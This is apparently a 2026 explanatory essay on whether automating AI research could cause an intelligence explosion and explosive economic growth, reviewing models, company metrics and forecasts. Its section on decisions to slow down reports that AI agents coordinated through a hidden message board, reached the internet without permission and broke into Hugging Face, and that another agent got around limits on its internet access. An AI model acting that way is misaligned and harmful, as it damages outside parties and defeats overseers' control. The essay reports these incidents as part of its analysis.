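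The delay might also shrink. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a Forethought paper by Daniel Eth and Davidson, argues that better algorithms make training runs and experiments more efficient, so companies could finish them sooner. Companies can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch. Ord expects such savings to run out. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but he doubts this would achieve much if the model inside stayed the same. Once the savings run out, he thinks progress might continue at a fast but steady exponential rate and finally level off.

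AI systems also need material to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also be unable to provide useful examples for a system that is already better than they are. In mathematics and programming, AI can instead learn from its own attempts, which can be checked quickly.

This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI agent can change a training program and measure whether the model now trains faster. It suits biology less well, since cell cultures take time to grow and the results are often unclear. Companies might therefore have enough data for AI to improve explosively at AI research, but not for equally rapid progress in other fields.

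### Tasks that AI can't yet do

The r model starts once AI does all AI research. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* starts earlier, when people still do the tasks that AI can't. Tadepalli objects to treating researchers as interchangeable, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

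In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, but an explosion can still happen if the share left to people shrinks fast enough. This requires the returns in efficiency and in capability to both be above 1. Capability determines how many of the tasks AI can do at all. He estimates the return in efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and the return in capability at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The capability estimate relies on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months.

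Tadepalli then ran the model many times with values drawn at random from the plausible ranges, and an explosion happened in 49% of the runs. The speed of efficiency progress accounted for most of the variation between runs that he could explain. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects how little anyone knows about it. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, and a shortage of compute for either would make an explosion less likely.

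### Forethought and its critics at Epoch AI

Forethought argues that once AI could do all AI research, software progress alone could plausibly cause an explosion, even if hardware stayed fixed. Eth and Davidson accept that retraining and experiments take time, but they don't think this would necessarily stop progress from accelerating.

The critics at Epoch AI put more weight on compute. They wrote, in a passage quoted in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, that if thinking and experiments are complements, acceleration "could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". They also said they knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two depend on each other. The dispute matters for forecasts such as *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI improves itself to superintelligence within a few years. That scenario may depend on whether algorithms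 can advance quickly enough, according to Josephson (2025) in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post in Epoch's newsletter.

The two sides are closer than they may seem. Eth and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors, and the calculation of a tenfold speed-up relies on estimates that Ho and Whitfill published through Epoch. Forethought claims that an explosion is plausible, and its critics say that nobody has good enough data to tell whether it would happen. Both can be right. The critics have the better case against anyone who treats 17 months as a forecast. But the data are also too poor to justify confidence that limited compute would prevent an explosion, since Whitfill and Wu's first estimate suggests that it wouldn't.

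### Telling an explosion from steady growth

Even if r is above 1 and nothing gets in the way, luck will affect the timing. Li and colleagues modelled progress as separate discoveries that arrive at random, and more often as the software improves. They used Chan and colleagues' figures to calculate when efficiency would become infinite. This date stands in for the explosion, since real progress would level off before then.

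They also asked how soon an ideal observer could tell that an explosion was under way. The observer sees every discovery as it happens, and knows the initial rate of discovery and exactly how strongly it would accelerate in an explosion. The observer must tell an explosion from steady growth with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

| Improvement from each discovery | 90% range for the explosion date, in months | Average months until the observer can tell | Average months left |
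|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5 to 17.9 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 13.4 to 21.0 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9.7 to 31.9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 6.9 to 57.0 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

With many small discoveries, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. The observer needs 130 discoveries to decide, but they come quickly enough to leave ten months' warning. When each discovery doubles efficiency, the observer needs only nine, but by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Nobody has measured how large a typical discovery in AI is, so we don't know which row is closest to reality. Li and colleagues present the figures as illustrations, not forecasts.

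Not knowing r makes the date even more uncertain. Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals for r, 0.73 to 2.09, and found a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The long waits come from values of r just above 1, where each doubling is barely faster than the last.

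A real observer would have much less information, because outsiders see published papers and finished models, often months after the discoveries behind them. They also don't know in advance how strong the acceleration would be, and weak acceleration looks just like steady growth in a short record. Ord adds that nobody can tell from any record of past returns whether growth will keep accelerating. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential, but continuing the pattern would never make it infinite.

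Better information would have to come from the companies. Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times. Chan and colleagues also want to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would help estimate r.

Even with good information, a government might have little time to act. Suppose it needs twelve months to prepare, and each discovery doubles efficiency. Li and colleagues calculate that, to have a 95% chance of being ready before the explosion date, it must start while a doubling is still expected to take at least 5.6 months. Training efficiency already doubles about every 4.5 months, so on these assumptions the government would have to start before AI takes over the research.

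## How much of AI research AI now does

Most models of an intelligence explosion start from the point where AI does all AI research. In early October 2026, no company claimed to have reached that point. AI agents, which can run programs as well as answer questions, wrote most of the code and ran many of the experiments at the leading companies. People still chose most of the problems and decided which results to believe.

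Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves, and none of them directly measures how much faster AI is improving as a result.

### Lines of code

Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent. The company counts lines that reached production and that it can trace to Claude. This probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing misses some of its code and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders put the figure at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

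The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since counting lines doesn't measure quality. Some of the extra work is also less valuable than what people were doing before. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought they would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic gives them as an example of work that wouldn't have been done otherwise, so they didn't replace four years of human work.

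Even a perfect count wouldn't measure how much faster research goes. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her time writing code. If Claude takes over all of it and needs no supervision, she finishes the same work in 60% of the time, which makes her about 1.7 times as productive. In practice she also has to check the code, and Anthropic says human review has become a new bottleneck.

Anthropic also surveyed 130 of its research employees in March 2026. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that a survey of technical workers by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People are bad at judging how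 much AI helps them, and an influential METR study in 2025 found that AI tools reduced the productivity of experienced programmers.

### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. For example, an engineer might ask for a program one part at a time at AL3, checking each part before going on, but ask for the whole program at AL4.

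By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories, some more detailed than others. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model used that evidence to assign the level of Claude's contribution, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. These ratings may be too generous, since the automated judge discussed earlier passed far too much freelance work.

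Claude may also have improved less quickly than the jump from 1% to 26% suggests. If most tasks were already just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have brought a quarter of them up to that level. The index also measures only who does the work, not how much sooner it gets done.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. People can't watch each of them, so automatic monitors check every action for danger and flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of those reach a person.

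### Experiments with a fixed goal

Claude's most impressive results come from tasks where someone has already decided what counts as success. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster on average. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

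The 52-fold speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so it doesn't show how much faster Anthropic could train its models, as the company warns. Comparing models is more informative, because they all start from the same code.

These gains may soon run into bottlenecks like those Thorstad described. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI may be much better at improving the parts of training that it can test quickly. This would produce a spurt of progress that stops when the other parts become the main constraint. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They worry that agents are only taking the low-hanging fruit, meaning the improvements that are easiest to find.

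Anthropic also gave agents a less tightly specified problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

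### Judgement

AI's ability to choose what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions where a person had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the person's choice. It preferred the suggestions of Anthropic's best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

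These were moments when people had done badly. On another 127 moments, where the person's next step had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one in ten of a researcher's decisions were bad, the judge would prefer the suggestions of a model with these scores about 24% of the time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites the 64% as evidence for acceleration without mentioning how Anthropic selected the cases, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

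OpenAI made a broader claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announcing that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve. Technology writer Ramez Naam reviewed OpenAI's results in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) and interpreted the scores on real research tasks as flat.

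OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have been 1% or less at the start, and the company didn't say what its agents had achieved with the extra computing power.

Independent tests of AI on complete research projects are rare. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the papers went similarly. An earlier automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards are usually lower than at the main conference. Two case studies can't show how often agents would fail, but they are the best available check on the companies'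 claims because the judges knew the problems well and had no obvious reason to favor the system.

Anthropic admits that its models still lag well behind people in choosing goals, and considers the objection that this matters most. It replies that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. I think this describes most laboratory work accurately, but it applies less well to the rare occasions when someone has a new idea that everyone else then scales up.

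### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizons are the best-known independent measure. METR pays programmers to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and sees how often an AI model succeeds at each. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and the time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI describes one task, writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes human programmers about eight hours. A model with an eight-hour horizon would succeed at about half of tasks that long. The eight hours are the time a human needs, and the model might need only twenty minutes.

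Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about twelve hours. Anthropic estimates that the horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months, up from a previous pace of once every seven months.

METR estimated that Mythos Preview has a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours. It considers estimates above that length unreliable because its test set has too few tasks that are long enough. When a model passes nearly every task, the results show that its horizon is long, but not whether it is 20 hours or 60. Longer tasks are expensive to add because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

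The measure also leaves out a lot of research. The tasks are mostly software problems with a clear way to check the answer, while a researcher may spend months on something without knowing whether there is an answer. And a 50% success rate is too low for work that nobody will check.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even if we knew exactly how much AI helps researchers, we would still have to work out how much this speeds up progress in AI. Experiments also need compute, so a laboratory whose staff work four times as fast doesn't make four times as much progress.

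Anthropic doesn't claim to have doubled its pace, and estimated that doing so through this channel would take about ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes and disputes this estimate. The author guesses that progress would double if people worked about 5 times as fast, and understands the corresponding figure in the AI Futures Project's model to be about 8.

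The disagreement changes what the staff survey implies about the pace of progress. If we accept the fourfold gain and assume that progress rises as a constant power of productivity, Anthropic's estimate implies that progress is about 30% faster than it would be without AI, the AI Futures figure implies 60%, and the Redwood author's guess implies 80%. Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress much.

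### Why the loop isn't yet self-sustaining

A one-off gain of 30% or 80% isn't enough for an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, tries to calculate whether progress now sustains its own acceleration. It multiplies three numbers, and if the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without extra people or chips.

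1. The first is the return to research, which plays the role of r. AI software had been getting about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also tripled, so they set this number at 1.
2. The second is how much capability improves when software becomes more efficient. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into one score. Making software three times as efficient adds about 7 points, which works out at 6.5 for this number in their units.
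3. The third is how much each extra point adds to research productivity. Nobody has measured it, so they worked out how large it would have to be. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

They then made a rough comparison with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain is about 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold to reach the threshold.

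This result is uncertain because it depends heavily on the first number, for software efficiency. The paper takes that number from a 2024 study, but also cites an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year once every part of the process is included. Chan and colleagues' doubling time of 4.5 months lies between the two. The table shows how the threshold changes if we vary only the software efficiency figure.

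| Improvement in software efficiency per year | Extra research productivity needed per point | Total gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% | 12 times |
| 6.3 times (doubling every 4.5 months) | 9% | 4.3 times |
| 10 times | 7% | 3.2 times |

In the last row, a real fourfold gain would already be enough. A twofold gain wouldn't be enough in any row, and Anthropic itself thinks four is too high, so the paper's conclusion is probably still right. The paper accepts that the return has been rising, which the average doesn't show. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain would be about 17% per point, above the highest threshold in the table.

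In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also say AI's contribution hasn't reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They cite the same calculation, so this isn't independent support for it.

### When forecasters expect an automated researcher

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

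Some of the spread in such forecasts comes from different assumptions about how fast the horizon doubles and how long it must be to replace a researcher. If a twelve-hour horizon in early 2026 doubles every four months, it reaches a month of full-time work in about May 2027 and a year of work in the middle of 2028. If it doubles every seven months, the dates are about May 2028 and the middle of 2030. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The same trend gives a later date if replacing a researcher takes a year-long horizon rather than a month-long one, or a success rate higher than 50%.

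The forecasts also concern different events. OpenAI's date is a target, which a company may announce partly to motivate staff and investors. Clark forecast what an AI system could do, but progress might still be slow if experiments needed more compute than anybody had. In a METR pilot survey from August 2025, which was about the speed of progress instead, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. These answers are more than a year old and came before most of the growth in agents' work, so they deserve less weight now.

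### Decisions to slow down

In 2026 companies interrupted this work several times, mostly because they had lost control of their agents. In July roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be taking separate, isolated cybersecurity tests. They set up a shared message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

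OpenAI went further in late September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. It paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Research agents need tools to write and run code, so this interrupted the feedback loop as well as the training of the next model. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, but set no date.

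These are what Chalmers called motivational defeaters, though fairly weak ones. Each company acted alone, for a limited time, and in response to a particular failure. Opposition to data centres may slow progress for longer. Local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for government regulation and a deliberate slowdown across the industry. Ghaffary describes the responses in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Sam Altman also favoured a slower pace, but he and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia argued that AI companies could manage this themselves. President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules. At the end of the month, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside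 audits, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). By early October, Amodei's proposal had led to promises to let outside evaluators into the companies, but no agreed limit on the pace of development.

Anthropic had said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such a deal would have to include companies in several countries and specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Compliance would be difficult to check, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses equipment that also has ordinary purposes. A company that secretly continued while its rivals stopped could take the lead.

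## Whether full automation would make the economy grow explosively

An economic singularity is a date at which an economy's output would become infinite. No real economy could reach one, so in practice the phrase describes growth that keeps accelerating until a physical limit stops it. Economists also discuss a weaker possibility, explosive growth, which often means that world output grows by at least 30% a year. That is about ten times the current rate and would double output in under three years.

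An intelligence explosion might not lead to full automation or explosive growth. If people still had to do the physical work, total output might rise only modestly. Output could grow very fast without an intelligence explosion if robots that never got cleverer could build more robots.

### Why replacing workers matters

A bakery with two ovens per baker makes more bread than a bakery with one, but a tenth oven per baker adds nothing. Companies can buy more ovens with their profits, but they can't produce more bakers. Long-run growth has therefore depended on new ideas, and the size of the population limits how many people can look for them.

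For most of history, more food allowed more people to survive, and more people had more ideas about how to grow food. This feedback weakened when people in richer countries began having fewer children. If machines could do all the work, this feedback could return more strongly, because companies could use their output to build more workers directly.

Suppose machines do everything, and each dollar's worth of machines produces A dollars of output a year. If the economy invests a share s of its output and a share δ of its machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at the rate

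sA − δ

Full automation doesn't guarantee fast growth. Suppose the economy invests 20% of its output, 5% of its machines wear out each year, and a dollar of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, which is roughly what a dollar of American capital produces now with people's help. Growth is then 3% a year. If a dollar of machines instead produces a dollar of output a year, growth is 15%.

In a paper first circulated in 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined what happens when technology also improves. If machines do all production but technology improves at its own steady rate, growth keeps accelerating, but output stays finite at every date. If machines also do the research, more output funds more research, which makes the machines more productive, and output can become infinite by a finite date.

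The table shows the annual growth rate of output in three versions of the example, starting with A = 1. In the last column, a tenfold increase in output improves technology by only 26%.

| Year | Technology never improves | Technology improves 2% a year | Technology improves as output grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 17% | 17% |
| 20 | 15% | 27% | 29% |
| 40 | 15% | 42% | 82% |
| 50 | 15% | 51% | 558% |
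| 52 | 15% | 54% | no value |

Even this weak feedback from output to technology is enough for a singularity. But every column describes an economy in which machines do all the work. Aghion and his co-authors stressed that if people still have to do some tasks, those tasks may limit how fast the whole economy can grow.

### Weak links

Thorstad points out that a process can become at most ten times faster if its last tenth doesn't speed up. The same kind of bottleneck can limit a whole economy. Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links."

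Tasks act as weak links if they are poor substitutes for one another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculated how much output rises if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, while the output of every other task stays the same. Output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the gain is 1/(1 − s), which matches Thorstad's tenfold limit when s is 0.9.

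The gain is larger if the people who used to do the automated tasks move to the remaining ones. The last column of the table gives an upper limit for σ = 0.5, in an economy where people originally did everything and can all switch to any task.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Output if other tasks don't expand | Output if all freed workers switch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
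| One third | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

Software makes up about 2% of American output, so on this reasoning an unlimited amount of today's software would make the country only about 2% richer. The calculation leaves out anything new people might invent with that software.

The result depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of the economy and prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, making cognitive work free and unlimited would raise output by less than a fifth. At 0.75 it would more than triple output, and at 1 it would make output infinite.

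Full automation would therefore affect growth differently from almost full automation. If machines do 99% of the work infinitely well, output is still finite, and its further growth depends on how quickly people improve at the other 1%. Jones and Tonetti put that rate of improvement at about 0.5% a year, so an economy with a few permanently human tasks could become far richer and then grow more slowly than today's. Their examples of tasks that people will probably do for at least several more decades include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

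### What past automation suggests

Machines have been taking over work for a long time without causing explosive growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that American growth has been close to 2% a year for 150 years. We each have access to about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but our productivity has risen far less than that.

To estimate how much automation has contributed to productivity growth, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's research tool list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far each was automated in different years. They estimate that the share of tasks automated across American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They also calculated that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating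 new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened.

They call the ChatGPT estimates a "heroic measurement", and the results depend heavily on them. If automation proceeded half as fast as estimated, the advantage of machines over people in private business could have been as small as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6. The 87% also falls to 57% if σ is 0.1.

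Jones and Tonetti used these results to simulate the future. In their model, automation produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines lead to more automation. They ran it with two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

If machines keep improving as they have in private business generally, growth rises only from 2% a year to about 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. Whether machines will eventually be able to do every task makes almost no visible difference for the next 75 years. The two cases differ noticeably only when few human tasks are left.

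In this simulation, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040 if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth at 4.2%, a rate the American economy hasn't sustained since, so it is better read as an extreme case than as a forecast. The numbers are also provisional, and by May 2026 Jones was showing slides with 2040 growth at 13%.

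Both simulations assume gradual automation, which critics think is a mistake. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because its author expects general-purpose robots around 2030. He argues that σ stops mattering much once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour, since companies can then build more of whatever is scarce. Jones and Tonetti's model implies the same, because its growth explodes once machines can do everything. The disagreement is therefore mostly about when robots will be able to do the last human tasks, and data on automation since 1950 aren't much help in predicting that. The blogger bases his date largely on extrapolating from AI's progress at cognitive tasks to physical ones, where there is much less evidence.

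In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) also attributes the wider disagreement largely to weak links. For the next decade or two, I think the economists have the better case. People still do a lot of essential physical work, and even very capable robots would take time to manufacture in large numbers.

### Where the compute comes from

Growth becomes explosive in only some of the models in which machines eventually do all essential work. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes an economy in which AI learns each task from data, and people produce more of that data whenever they do the task. People therefore train their own replacements by working. The data make machines more productive, which raises output and generates more data.

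If the stock of machines is fixed, this feedback isn't enough for an explosion. Machines gradually take over more tasks, but the last ones take a very long time to automate, and growth fades. Growth can explode if companies can reinvest output in robots, data centres and computing power. More machines then produce more data, which makes every machine more productive and leaves more output to invest. Farboodi and colleagues proved that output can become infinite in a finite time, even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another and each extra batch of data helps much less than the last.

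Weak links don't prevent explosive growth in the model because machines eventually do every task. This is a strong assumption. The model lets machines become arbitrarily good at any task given enough data, whereas a real robot might be limited by its motors or by what anyone can learn from the available data.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a different result. He extends his model of production and wages to science, so that AI can do all the research as well as all the essential production. Ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and a parameter β measures how quickly. If β is 2, each doubling of technology makes the next 1% improvement four times as hard. In the long run

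growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

If compute grows 10% a year and β is 2, output grows 15% a year. Part of this comes from using more compute in production, and the rest from using it to improve technology. Growth is faster than it would be without AI scientists, but it is still exponential, so there is no singularity.

Restrepo gets this result because he assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate, however rich the economy becomes. Farboodi and colleagues let companies use their output to buy machines, including compute. If we change Restrepo's model in the same way, by spending a fixed share of output on compute at a constant price, its economy also grows explosively. More compute produces more output and better technology, which together make compute grow at an ever faster rate.

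Companies pay for chips with revenue and investors' money, so Restrepo's assumption looks too restrictive for a period when chip production can still expand. It becomes more reasonable if something other than money, such as electricity supply, limits how fast anyone can add compute.

Growth could still be extraordinary without a singularity. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. If β were 2 and compute kept growing at that rate after AI could do everything, his formula would give output growth of more than 40% a year.

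### Testing for an approaching singularity

In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus asked whether a singularity was already visible in economic data. In his model, computing keeps getting cheaper and is a good substitute for labour (the elasticity of substitution is above 1), so businesses use more and more of it. Eventually nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, and growth accelerates without limit.

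If we were approaching such a singularity, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital's share of income should be rising. Nordhaus ran seven tests of this kind, mostly on American data, and five came out against a singularity. The other two came out in favour, because capital's share of income was rising and computers and software made up a growing part of the capital stock. But at the pace he observed, these trends would have taken roughly a century to produce a singularity, and he concluded that it was not near.

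Newer figures don't change this much. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of income in private business was 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 100% in about 150 years. Jones's slides also show that computers still account for only a few per cent of American income. Their prices have fallen so fast that people spend little on them in total, despite using them everywhere. We would expect this if computing were a weak substitute for other things.

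These are good reasons to doubt that a singularity of Nordhaus's kind is close, but they don't rule out other kinds. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, output explodes even if machines and people are poor substitutes at every stage before the end. In one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, capital's share stays near 36% while growth accelerates. An economy on either path might fail several of Nordhaus's tests until machines had taken over most of the remaining tasks.

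### Regulation, factories and energy

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for explosive growth in 2023. They thought it could come from AI workers whose numbers grow with investment, from how quickly such a workforce could expand, and from a one-time jump in output if machines took over a lot of work within a few years. They considered nine objections and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Regulation and physical bottlenecks were among the main questions they left open.

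Regulation could preserve a weak link that technology could otherwise remove. For example, if a licensed engineer had to inspect every new building in person, construction could grow only as fast as the number of inspections. If a country with such rules grew 3% a year while a rival of the same size grew 30%, the rival's economy would be about ten times as large as its own after a decade. That would put strong pressure on governments to relax the rules, though they have restricted valuable technologies before, including nuclear power.

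Building the machines is another difficulty. American capital is worth about two and a half years of output. At that ratio, growing 30% a year would mean investing almost 90% of output, which would leave very little to live on. If machines became so productive that the whole capital stock was worth only one year's output, investing 35% would be enough. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that can do every job and that cost much less relative to what they produce.

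Slow experiments could delay those cheaper machines, as they could delay AI research. But once machines are cheap enough, growth of 15% or even 30% a year requires only more copies of machines that already work, not further discoveries. The slowness of experiments is therefore a better argument against a singularity than against explosive growth.

Energy would eventually limit growth. The world uses about 20 terawatts, while roughly 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If output grew 30% a year, it would be about 700 times as large after 25 years. Energy use growing at the same rate would by then equal about 8% of that sunlight, and ten years later would exceed all of it. Better efficiency could postpone the limit, but growth this fast could last only a few decades on Earth. By then the economy could be hundreds or thousands of times its present size.

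## What human labour would be worth if AI could do every job

Explosive growth would make the world richer, but people who live on wages would share in it only if employers still paid for their work. According to the redundancy claim, employers wouldn't, because people would add nothing to production. In the main economic models of full automation, however, people still add something and earn a wage, and the dispute is over whether anyone could live on it.

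### Comparative advantage

A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still benefits from employing him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend operating. Economists say the secretary has a comparative advantage in typing, since he gives up less than she does by spending an hour on it.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith applied this idea to an AI that is better than people at every job. In his example, a unit of compute produces $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 an hour. Suppose she would produce $50 an hour as an engineer.

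| Who does what | AI | Human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does engineering, human sees patients | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |
| AI does engineering, human does nothing | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| AI sees patients, human does engineering | $1,000 | $50 | $1,050 |

The AI is five times better than the human at medicine, but the best arrangement still has the human seeing the patients, because compute is limited and human work doesn't use any.

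The example depends on compute being worth $2,000 an hour. Suppose companies build so many chips that the same unit rents for $10 an hour. An hour of the AI's medical work is worth five of the doctor's, so nobody will pay her more than a fifth of the AI's price, or $2 an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, and employing her still makes the economy better off, but only by $2 an hour. Comparative advantage implies some gain from trade, but that gain can be too small to keep her fed.

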